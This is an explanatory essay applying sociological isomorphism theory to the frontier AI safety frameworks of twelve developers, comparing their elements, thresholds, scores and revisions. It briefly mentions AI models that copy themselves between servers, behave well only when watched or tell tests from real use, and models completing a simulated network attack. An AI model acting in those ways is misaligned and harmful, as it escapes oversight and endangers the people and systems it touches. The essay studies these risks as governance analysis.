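# Institutional isomorphism and convergence among Western frontier AI safety frameworks

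## What the safety frameworks are and what sociologists mean by isomorphism

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out how it will test them for severe risks and what it will do if one proves dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other developers have followed. The titles differ (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework), but most share a template in which the developer names a dangerous capability, tests for it, and applies predetermined safeguards or stops when a model crosses a threshold.

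Ten of the twelve developers are Western, meaning North American or European: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The other two, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, are useful mainly as comparisons.

Sociologists have studied for decades why organizations in the same line of work come to resemble one another. They call the process isomorphism, a term borrowed from mathematics that means sameness of form. They developed the theory by studying schools, hospitals and ordinary firms, long before AI safety frameworks existed, and very little published work applies it to AI developers. Most of the links between the theory and the frameworks are therefore inferences, and some are weaker than others.

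### One model's path through a framework

Suppose a developer is finishing an AI model called Heron. Each step in this invented example has counterparts in real documents, many of which are excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, says it introduced the idea of these safety frameworks in 2023.

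The developer starts with its staff's worry that someone with a little laboratory training could use Heron to make a known pathogen. This is a threat model, a plausible way that a model's capabilities could lead to catastrophic harm. The most common threats across the frameworks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some developers add others, such as models that copy themselves between servers, or models that behave well only when watched.

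The developer uses the threat to set a capability threshold, which describes the level of ability at which it will need stronger safeguards. Heron's threshold might be that the model gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological agent. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is similar, but it specifies that the help must go beyond what the novice could have got from the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats a textbook does not cross it. Higher thresholds cover worse cases. OpenAI's "Critical" level, for instance, includes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

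Researchers next test the model, for example with an uplift trial, in which they give novices a task, let some of them use the model, and measure how much better they do than the rest. Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and also tested whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen and how well it answered questions from a biology benchmark. Testers have to avoid underestimating the model. If Heron refuses a question because its developer trained it to refuse, the refusal reveals little about what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI has therefore tested versions of its models without the safeguards. It judged one such version of its deep research system to be close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

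Test results are often less clear than the template suggests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A developer may therefore add safeguards because it cannot show that a model is below the threshold, even if it has not shown that the model is above it. The report also found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a good result is weaker evidence than it once was.

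If Heron crosses the threshold, or might have, its developer needs two kinds of safeguard. The first is security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them gets Heron without its restrictions. On the research institute RAND's security scale, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-grade hacking organizations. The second kind restricts use, for example by filtering questions about pathogens or limiting who has access.

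If the security work is unfinished on the planned release date, the developer holds Heron back. If the model has more dangerous abilities, the developer may also have to stop building it. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model at its High level, and during development for a model at its Critical level, whether or not it plans to release the model. In its first framework, Meta committed to stop development if a model reached the company's critical threshold and nobody could mitigate the risk. Developers also set rules about who makes the decision, who checks it, and how often to revise the framework.

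Developers have since rewritten the halt more conspicuously than any other step. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of all twelve frameworks and traced what happened to individual commitments. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models got ahead of its safety procedures. Under the October 2024 version, its chief executive and a designated safety officer could instead approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the unilateral pause, and Anthropic now promises only to delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead over competitors. In April 2026 Meta changed its response to a "high" risk model from not releasing it to deploying it with mitigations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind can now both take into account what other developers have released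 when making their own decisions.

So the template fits the form in which the frameworks spread better than it fits some of the texts now in force. It also fit some developers only loosely from the start, such as Cohere and NVIDIA, which put more weight on risks specific to particular uses than on catastrophic risks.

### Who published when

The table gives the date of each developer's first framework and its latest version. It also marks which frameworks came before the Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024, in which 16 companies, later 20, promised to publish a framework.

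| Developer | Title at first publication | First published | Seoul commitments | Latest version in Zhu's record (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Before | v3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 | Before | Version 2, 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Before | v3.1, 17 April 2026 |
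| Naver (comparison) | AI Safety Framework | 17 June 2024 | After | 2.0, 7 July 2026 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 2 July 2024 | After | First version |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | After | v2, as Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 7 April 2026 |
| G42 (comparison) | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 | After | First version |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 | After | February 2026 |
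| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 9 February 2025 | After | First version |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | 10 February 2025 | After | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 June 2026 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 11 February 2025 | After | First version |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 17 February 2025 | After | First version |

Zhu took the dates from the developers' pages and announcements, and then from Internet Archive captures. They fit what METR recorded at the time. The March 2025 edition of METR's comparison already includes all twelve frameworks, with xAI's still a draft, and METR's *Published company policies* also lists v3.4 as Anthropic's current text. By Zhu's dates, three of the twelve developers published before the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind by only four days, though Zhu loosely describes the twelve as publishing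 after it.

Those three matter for any explanation, because a pledge cannot have caused a document that existed before it. (The pledge might have hurried Google DeepMind while it was still being negotiated, and this is hard to rule out because the gap is so small.) After Magic's policy in July 2024 there was a gap of seven months, and then seven developers published within fifteen days, around the AI summit in Paris. It would be surprising if all seven had independently finished their work on catastrophic risk at the same time.

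Signing was evidently not enough to make every developer publish a framework, though. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one when METR compiled the list, including the French developer Mistral AI and the American company Inflection AI. Of the twelve developers that did publish, five have issued only one version, while Anthropic has issued nine.

### DiMaggio and Powell on sameness

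The best-known account of why organizations become alike comes from Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. According to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, Powell used to see colorfully dressed students dash into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes. He and DiMaggio, both young academics, wondered what causes such sameness. Their article on the question became the most cited in the history of the *American Sociological Review*.

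In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organizations are so alike in form and practice. Earlier sociologists had mostly asked why they differ. The term "iron cage" comes from Max Weber, who thought competition and the pursuit of efficiency pushed organizations towards the same rational, bureaucratic shape. DiMaggio and Powell argued that by their own time, the state and the professions were mainly responsible for making organizations alike.

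The process takes place in an organizational field, the set of organizations that deal with and watch one another. For the safety frameworks, the field would include not only the competing developers but also the evaluators who test their models, the governments that regulate them or might do so, and the critics who read what they publish. DiMaggio and Powell saw a paradox in fields that have already formed, where people acting rationally make their organizations more alike even as they try to change them. Each manager has sensible reasons for the next reform, but managers across the field have much the same reasons and much the same examples to copy.

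They named three mechanisms. Coercive isomorphism comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy, which means outsiders accept that an organization behaves as one of its kind should. The clearest case is a law with penalties. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of about four decades of this research, includes less obvious cases in which an organization depends on another for funding or business. A body that wants a state grant adopts the accounting practices the state prefers, and a supplier gets the quality certificate its customer demands. Similarly, an AI developer might write a framework because a government has asked for one, or because it wants to sell to a government that may ask later.

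Mimetic isomorphism occurs when managers are unsure what to do and copy organizations that seem successful or influential. Nobody has to compel them, and the copied practice may not suit their own organization. Researchers have found that firms imitate prestigious peers and peers they regard as similar to themselves.

Normative isomorphism occurs when organizations become alike because their professionals have had similar training, bring similar ideas of proper practice to their jobs, and keep in touch with one another. If the staff who write safety frameworks learned the subject in the same places and consult the same advisers, their frameworks will probably look alike even if no employer deliberately copies another.

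It is not always possible to tell the three mechanisms apart in a real case. One study in Boxenbaum and Jonsson's review followed a bank that set out to imitate other firms' practices. It chose highly prestigious firms, as mimetic isomorphism would suggest, but also firms from which it had hired its executives, which looks more like the effect of professionals moving between firms. Boxenbaum and Jonsson add that there has been little research on how the mechanisms interact. That is a serious gap for AI, where safety researchers move between a handful of developers and an evaluator may advise a company one month and a government the next.

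### When the better form wins

Competitive isomorphism is sociologists' older and simpler explanation of similarity: organizations that face the same problem adopt the same solution because it works. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe two versions. In one, managers deliberately adapt to the same technical conditions, each seeking the best fit. In the other, organizations with unsuitable forms fail and the survivors resemble one another, even if managers learn nothing.

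DiMaggio and Powell did not claim to have refuted this, nor did they claim that organizations always converge. In Beckert's reading (*Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, 2010), they wanted another explanation for convergence where it occurs, one that did not depend on markets forcing everyone to be rational.

Selection, in which poorly adapted organizations fail and the survivors resemble each other, seems a poor explanation for the similarity of safety frameworks. Only seventeen months separate Anthropic's first policy from NVIDIA's, and no developer is known to have failed in that time for lack of a good framework. Deliberate adaptation is more plausible. Developers build similar models with similar methods, and they may have studied the same evidence and independently concluded that testing against thresholds was sensible. If so, the frameworks are alike because developers face the same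 problem, and the sociology of conformity adds little to the explanation.

### Meyer and Rowan on structure as display

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, had already questioned whether organizations adopt their policies to get work done. They distinguished an organization's formal structure, meaning its offices, programs, policies and goals, from its daily work. They cited research in which the structure often did not coordinate the work, contrary to the usual theory. Staff broke rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspections were too vague to control anybody.

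Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations have formal blueprints because society supplies ready-made ideas of what a proper organization contains, and an organization that contains those things gains legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival. They called these ideas "rationalized myths". A myth in this sense can be true, but people take its value for granted without checking whether it works in the case at hand. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is the economic forecast. Even if nobody reads or believes it, it reassures investors, and if the plan fails, the managers can show that they proceeded prudently. Safety departments and No Smoking signs are similar, because an organization without them looks negligent whether or not anyone enforces the rules.

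Meyer and Rowan expected this to matter most where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. An education, for example, is much harder for a buyer to inspect than a car. Protection against AI catastrophe looks like an extreme case, since most years would pass without a disaster whether the framework was good or useless. Applying their argument to AI is an inference, but it follows closely from what they wrote.

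Structures that organizations adopt for the sake of appearance can interfere with their work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations cope by decoupling, which means letting their daily activity diverge from their formal policy. The term now covers both failing to carry out a policy and carrying it out faithfully without achieving the result that justified it. Meyer and Rowan described a version of the second when they remarked that hospitals treat patients instead of curing them. A developer could likewise skip a test it promised to run, or run every test on schedule but use tests that miss the danger.

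Decoupling need not involve deceit. In Meyer and Rowan's account, people in decoupled organizations often believe in the organization and work hard, through informal means, to get good results. But decoupling does rely on outsiders' trust, so these organizations try to minimize inspection. The account also implies that firms in an industry will have similar formal structures but vary a good deal in actual practice. If that is right, a close match between two published frameworks is weak evidence that the two companies do the same things.

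They also saw that organizations can influence the institutions that put pressure on them. Powerful organizations try to write their own procedures into public standards and law, and their rivals then have to compete under rules that suit the powerful ones. A developer with an early framework might be a source of the pressure that later developers feel.

### Telling the explanations apart

The resemblance among the Western frameworks cannot show what caused it, since every explanation above would produce it. Resemblance is also hard to measure. Boxenbaum and Jonsson complain that the theory never specified in what respect organizations should become alike, which makes it difficult, even after three decades of research, to determine how well the evidence supports it. Researchers studying British public bodies found a great deal of isomorphism when they measured compliance with outside pressure,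 but much less when they measured convergence on a common practice. An early study of American schools found more similarity in the upper levels of administration than nearer the classroom. Two AI frameworks may likewise have similar headings but quite different thresholds.

A better approach is to look for cases where the explanations imply different results. Zhu does this for one narrow question, why developers leave some revisions out of their summaries of changes. If the cause is ordinary specialization, where whoever writes the summary doesn't know about every edit, developers should omit changes that strengthen their commitments about as often as changes that weaken them. If the cause is decoupling, they should omit the weakening changes more often. The evidence leaned towards decoupling, but only under the stricter of Zhu's two definitions of an unannounced change.

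The same approach can work for the frameworks as a whole. The table covers the three mechanisms and two rival accounts: that developers came to agree about the risks, and that they adopted an expected form to look responsible. The entries are inferences from sociological work that was not written with AI in mind.

| Explanation | Timing | Which elements spread | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying leaders (mimetic) | Followers publish some time after a prominent developer, without needing a new rule or discovery | The leader's visible features, including arbitrary ones and ones that suit the follower badly | Uneven, since a text is easier to copy than a testing team |
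| Shared experts (normative) | Publication follows hiring, advice or guidance from the same circle of people | Specialist concepts and test methods, including details that outsiders would hardly notice | Similar wherever those experts have real authority |
| Pledges and law (coercive) | Publication clusters near deadlines, and revisions follow new legal duties | Whatever the pledge or law lists, and little beyond it | Good where someone checks and can punish, thin elsewhere |
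| Agreement about the risks | Publication follows new evidence of danger, and comes first from developers with the most capable models | Measures that address the danger, with differences where the models differ | Close to the text, even when nobody is looking |
| Looking responsible | Publication follows public attention, such as a summit or a scandal | Visible and cheap elements, while costly promises stay vague or disappear | Departs from the text when following it becomes expensive, and resists inspection |

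Timing is the easiest column to check but probably the least decisive. The rush of February 2025 is consistent with companies meeting a deadline, but a summit also gives companies a reason to look responsible, and a company in a hurry is likely to copy others. The other two columns distinguish the explanations better, though evidence on conduct is harder to get because much of what a developer does with an unreleased model is not public.

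There is also no reason to expect the same answer for all ten companies. When Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, it had no earlier framework to copy and no pledge to honor, whereas NVIDIA published its own in February 2025, shortly after a summit and with eleven examples available.

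## How alike the frameworks are

The ten Western frameworks have converged a long way in structure but much less in substance. On average, they contain more than 80% of the elements that METR lists as common to such documents. But one developer may spend three pages on an element that another covers in a sentence, and developers that describe a threshold in nearly the same words do not always mean the same thing.

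### Which elements the frameworks contain

In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, METR recorded which frameworks contain each of nine elements. Six appeared in the Heron example: capability thresholds, model weight security, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, and testing that brings out a model's full abilities. The other three are a testing schedule, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the document.

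The ten Western developers' frameworks contain 75 of the 90 elements they would have if each included all nine. All ten have provisions for weight security, deployment safeguards, accountability and updating. Eight have capability thresholds. Seven have conditions for halting deployment, seven have conditions for halting development (not the same seven), and seven have a testing schedule. Six include a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing.

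The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contain all nine elements, and Amazon's contains eight. All six companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Magic's framework has seven elements, xAI's six, NVIDIA's five and Cohere's four. Of the two non-Western companies included for comparison, G42 has all nine and Naver has five, so the template is not limited to the West.

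The same data give a figure for how alike any two frameworks are. Jaccard similarity, which the Swiss botanist Paul Jaccard devised to compare the plants of different places, is the number of elements two documents share, divided by the number that at least one of them has:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two frameworks with the same elements have a similarity of 1, and two with no elements in common have a similarity of 0. Elements that both lack are not counted. xAI's framework has six elements, and Cohere's has four of those six and no others, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. OpenAI's has all nine elements and NVIDIA's has five, so their similarity is 5/9, or 0.56. The average over all 45 pairs of Western developers is 0.73.

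That average probably overstates how similar the frameworks are. All ten share four elements, so no pair can score below 4/9, and those four have the least to do with AI. A hospital's policy on controlled drugs would have them too: a locked cabinet, limits on who gets the drugs, a named person responsible, and periodic review. Without those four elements, the frameworks fill 35 of 50 cells, and the average similarity falls to 0.48. The score for OpenAI and NVIDIA falls to 1/5, and the score for xAI and Cohere falls to zero because Cohere has none of the five remaining elements.

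The list also favors the three frameworks it was based on. METR first published it in August 2024, after studying the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so everyone else's count measures resemblance to those three. The table could not show any features that the followers shared but the leaders lacked. For example, Cohere and NVIDIA both cover unlawful discrimination and rate risks by likelihood and severity. A list based on their documents might include those two features, and several of the leaders would then have gaps.

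The leaders have also changed their frameworks since 2024. METR's table uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 with one that GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as substantially updated. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a roadmap of public safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outside experts review. Neither the roadmap nor the reports are among the nine elements, so a count of 9 out of 9 means that a framework has the parts that the leaders' frameworks had in 2024.

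### Different texts in the same cell

METR prints the passages behind its table, and some of them have little in common. On halting development, OpenAI instructs that work stop until it has specified adequate safeguards for a model at its Critical level. NVIDIA states only that it has mechanisms to pause development "when necessary", without explaining when that would be. For Google DeepMind, METR uses the same passage for halting development and halting deployment. That passage lists examples of when a model's risk would be acceptable, and readers have to infer that the company would otherwise stop.

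xAI's thresholds differ in kind from the others. Instead of describing a dangerous ability, xAI set a limit on how often its finished model may answer forbidden questions about biology and chemistry: fewer than 1 in 20. That is a test of the safeguard. If xAI doubled its model's knowledge of pathogens and the model refused as reliably as before, it would still pass. xAI's threshold for loss of control is similar. The model must lie less than half the time on a benchmark that puts it under pressure to be dishonest.

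METR's overview lists cyber operations among the dangers Anthropic's policy covers, but the policy said only that the subject needed investigation and that the right threshold was not yet clear.

The frameworks cover similar dangers. All ten Western frameworks except Cohere's cover chemical or biological weapons, and all ten at least mention cyberattacks or malicious software. Six treat automated AI research as a danger in its own right, while Meta's considers it only as something that could make other dangers worse.

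### How strong the elements are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded how fully and firmly twelve frameworks addressed a set of criteria, whereas a checklist gives the same credit to a firm promise and a passing mention. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. A bare acknowledgement earned 10%, a moderately detailed treatment earned 50%, and "we may" earned less than "we will". They then combined the scores under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance.

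The overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Leaving out Naver and G42 doesn't change these figures. The table lists the scores beside METR's count of elements.

| Developer | Elements present (of 9) | Elements missing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | None | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | None | 33% |
| Meta | 9 | None | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | None | 20% |
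| Microsoft | 9 | None | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development | 18% |
| Magic | 7 | Halting deployment, full abilities | 11% |
| xAI | 6 | Halting development, full abilities, schedule | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | Thresholds, halting deployment, full abilities, schedule | 16% |
| Cohere | 4 | Thresholds, both halts, full abilities, schedule | 8% |

The two measures agree about the extremes, but the checklist misses many of the differences in between. The first five frameworks are identical by Jaccard similarity, yet their scores range from 18% to 34%. Microsoft has every element and NVIDIA has only five, yet their scores differ by two percentage points.

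Frameworks that share an element can also differ widely in how precisely they specify it. METR credits xAI with security for its model weights, but Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 0% for its security measures because it wrote only that it had implemented appropriate standards. Amazon scored 74% with nearly three pages that name specific encryption standards. METR credits nine of the twelve developers with testing schedules, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve 10% or less for how precisely they set the frequency of tests. At least four of the developers METR credits therefore scored 10% or less, partly because METR accepts general statements, such as Amazon's that it tests on an ongoing basis. Anthropic scored 100% for saying it would consider a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements.

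METR and Stelling and colleagues sometimes disagree about whether a framework contains an element at all. METR leaves xAI's cell for halting development empty. Stelling and colleagues score xAI at 50%, among the four best on this point, for saying that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, though they call the commitment heavily hedged. Both readings seem defensible, which suggests that even counting elements takes some judgment.

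The spread of the scores matters more here than their overall level, because Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard and expected a young industry to fall short of it. They also assessed only what each document says, so a high score does not show that a developer keeps its promises or that the promises are well designed. A framework could, for example, state a threshold clearly but set it far too high. Two frameworks can also get the same total with different strengths. xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16%, but xAI did better on identifying and analyzing risks, and NVIDIA on treating and governing them.

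### Are the weaker frameworks thinner copies?

The other developers' frameworks seem to be more than abridged versions of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer would score 54% if, for every criterion, it adopted the best provision in any of the twelve frameworks. If the others were only thinner copies of Anthropic's, this combined framework would score 34%, the same as Anthropic's own. The extra 20 points come from provisions in other frameworks that were rated higher than Anthropic's. Some of that difference is probably noise, since taking the highest of twelve judgments on each criterion favors generous ones, but it would take a lot of noise to explain all of it.

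The variety is greatest in governance, where the combined framework would score 75% and the best real one, Anthropic's, scores 49%. It is smallest in risk analysis, where the combined framework would score 39% and the best real one, OpenAI's, scores 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from banks or airlines, but that good methods for analyzing the risks of frontier AI don't exist yet. If so, developers differ most in the area where they have the most existing practices to choose from.

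For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the study regards as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Cohere, which ranked last overall, has the clearest process for prioritizing the most severe and probable risks. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Microsoft is the most explicit about which executives are responsible for risk. G42 scored 90% both for a management committee on AI risk and for annual outside audits, but these scores warrant some caution because SaferAI, as the study discloses, helped write G42's framework.

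A large company might already do most of these things for other reasons, and it may have kept those risk management habits when it borrowed a template for its framework. Stelling and colleagues raise the less flattering possibility that a company far from the frontier can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on the promise.

The frameworks are also alike in what they leave out. None of the twelve developers promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. None scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk it had not already listed, or for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users get past them. These shared gaps are harder to interpret than shared features, because developers may have copied one another's omissions or each found the same task too difficult. For undiscovered risks,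 difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's first framework included a team effort to identify new categories of risk. The followers did not adopt it, and OpenAI later dropped it.

### Biological thresholds: similar words

A framework's thresholds are supposed to settle when a developer must act, so differences in meaning matter most there. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. They want common minimum thresholds for the industry, which gives them a reason to stress the differences, but they quote the wording so readers can judge for themselves.

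They found the most overlap in the lower biological threshold, where all three companies describe a model that gives significant help to people with modest expertise or resources. The passages that METR collected in December 2025 allow a wider comparison. The table leaves out Cohere and NVIDIA, which have no capability thresholds.

| Developer | Who gets the help | What it would let them do | Compared with |
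|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Not stated |
| OpenAI (High) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat | The tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft (High) | People with a science education, or experts | Develop and deliver a known threat, or a novel one for experts | Not stated |
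| Amazon | Non-experts | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Public research and existing tools |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Carry out complex laboratory work | All other means |
| Magic | Non-experts | Synthesize a viable pandemic agent | Not stated |
| xAI | Any user | Get answers to 1 in 20 forbidden questions | Not applicable |

The rows are similar enough that someone who had read one of these documents would recognize most of the others, but a model could cross some of the thresholds and not others. Magic's threshold requires a biological agent that could cause a pandemic, while OpenAI's requires only a known threat. Amazon's requires that a non-expert succeed reliably.

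The last column may matter most over time. OpenAI's 2021 baseline is fixed, but Amazon compares its model with whatever research and tools are publicly available, and those keep improving. Meta counted only what its model would "uniquely enable", so its model could in principle stay below the threshold because a rival's was equally dangerous. If all three released equally capable models in a year when free tools already gave a novice most of the same help, OpenAI might well have to treat its model as High, while Amazon's and Meta's models might not reach their thresholds. Stelling and colleagues also warn that when developers use competitors as the baseline, one developer lowering its standards lowers the baseline for the rest.

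Developers have reached different verdicts under similar wording. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower threshold. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 reached its High threshold but treated it as if it had. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. The models may have differed, or the companies may have read similar sentences differently, and the published wording is too vague to show which. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold. Anterola and colleagues therefore call the convergence "only textual".

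The upper biological thresholds have less in common, even in their wording. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that helps an expert, whereas Anthropic's current version describes one that can replace the expert, doing work for a well-funded team that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Google DeepMind has no second biological level.

### Automated research: the same idea with different numbers

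The three companies agree more about automated AI research, at least in their concern that AI systems will speed up the development of better AI systems. Anterola and colleagues think a common threshold based on the rate of AI progress would fit the language all three already use.

The rates differ considerably, however. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic uses a doubling of the rate of progress, if automation plausibly explains much of it, or models that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number. If automation tripled the pace of progress at all three companies, Anthropic would pass its threshold, OpenAI would not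 meet that particular test, and Google DeepMind would have to decide what "substantially" means. OpenAI does have an earlier trigger, its High level, for a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a mid-career research engineer would.

### Cyberattacks: a missing threshold

The frameworks differ most clearly on cyberattacks. OpenAI has two thresholds, Google DeepMind has one, and Anthropic has none. OpenAI's High level covers models that automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or that automate finding and exploiting important vulnerabilities. Its Critical level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent to the Critical level.

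OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger, but they measure different things. OpenAI describes what the model can do. Google DeepMind describes the result, which is additional expected harm at severe scale. Anterola and colleagues write expected harm from one kind of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The additional harm from AI is the total with AI minus the total without it, summed over all the kinds of attack.

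A model can reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Suppose that criminals attempt some kind of attack 1,000 times a year, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that each success does $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year. A model that raises the success rate to 20% adds $1.8 billion. If criminals made only 50 attempts a year, the same model would add $90 million. OpenAI's testers should give the same answer in both cases, because the model's ability is the same. Google DeepMind's testers would also need to know how common and how damaging the attacks are, so they might well give different answers.

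Anthropic never set the threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy postponed the decision, version 3.0 dropped the category without resolving it, and later versions have not restored it. Version 3.4, of July 2026, has four thresholds, which cover known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists threshold changes only for automated research and novel weapons.

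Two releases in April 2026 show the effect of this gap. Anterola and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. These rates are uncertain with so few attempts (two successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%), but no earlier model in the comparison had completed the attack. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started an access program for trusted users, as its framework had led people to expect. Anterola and colleagues judged that Mythos Preview would also have met OpenAI's definition of High, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy.

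Anthropic still took precautions. It gave Mythos to a group of organizations that secure critical software. Its generally available models have safeguards that block most cyber work, with fewer restrictions for security professionals it has vetted, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). This is fairly close to what OpenAI did. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict similar documents and different practice, but in at least one case the reverse happened. However, Anthropic had not told the public in advance when it would act or what it would do. In November 2026 the company delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), although version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains no cyber threshold that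 could have required the delay.

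## Copying the leaders under uncertainty

A company writing its first safety framework in late 2024 had to decide which dangers to cover, how capable a model could be before it needed stronger safeguards, and which safeguards would be enough. Nobody could tell it the right answers, but its staff could read what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. According to the theory of mimetic isomorphism, organizations in this position will copy others.

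DiMaggio and Powell hypothesized that the less certain an organization is about which methods produce the results it wants, the more it will model itself on organizations it thinks are successful. They expected ambiguous goals to have the same effect, for two reasons. An organization with vague goals can't easily point to results, so it depends more on looking proper. Its members can also avoid a painful argument about what they are trying to achieve by adopting someone else's procedures. DiMaggio and Powell also expected whole fields to become alike faster when there were few visible organizational models to choose from.

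AI developers fit these conditions well. They have no agreed figure for an acceptable risk of catastrophe, and they want their models to be both competitive and safe. They often cannot tell from their tests whether a model is dangerous. At the end of 2024 only five frameworks existed, three of them from the best-known developers.

### Why copying is cheap and easy to defend

Inventing a policy takes more work than borrowing one, as Tolbert and Zucker argued in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations* (1994). A follower can also treat earlier adopters as having tested the policy. Each adoption makes the next more likely, because managers take the choices of others as evidence and give less weight to their own judgment. Tolbert and Zucker noted that economists had recently modeled the same process.

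A small example shows how far this can go. Suppose the template is as likely to be bad as good, and that each developer's own research gives the right answer two times in three. Developer A's research favors the template, so A adopts it. B's research agrees, and B adopts it too. C's research is unfavorable, but C can infer that A and B both had favorable results (assuming that B would have trusted its own research if it had disagreed with A). For C, the odds that the template is good are

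2/1 × 2/1 × 1/2 = 2 to 1

so C adopts it against its own evidence. D can learn nothing from C's decision, because C would have adopted the template whatever its research had found. D is therefore in the position that C was in, and so is everyone after D. Twelve developers could end up with the same template on the evidence of two, and if the template is bad, there is a 1 in 9 chance that both of those were misled.

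Evidence about results can break such a chain of copying. Tolbert and Zucker expected followers to watch what happened to earlier adopters. For example, a hospital considering a new hygiene routine can look at infection rates in hospitals that already use it. But nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety framework has prevented. In 2024, a follower could mainly see that Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks and continued to release models.

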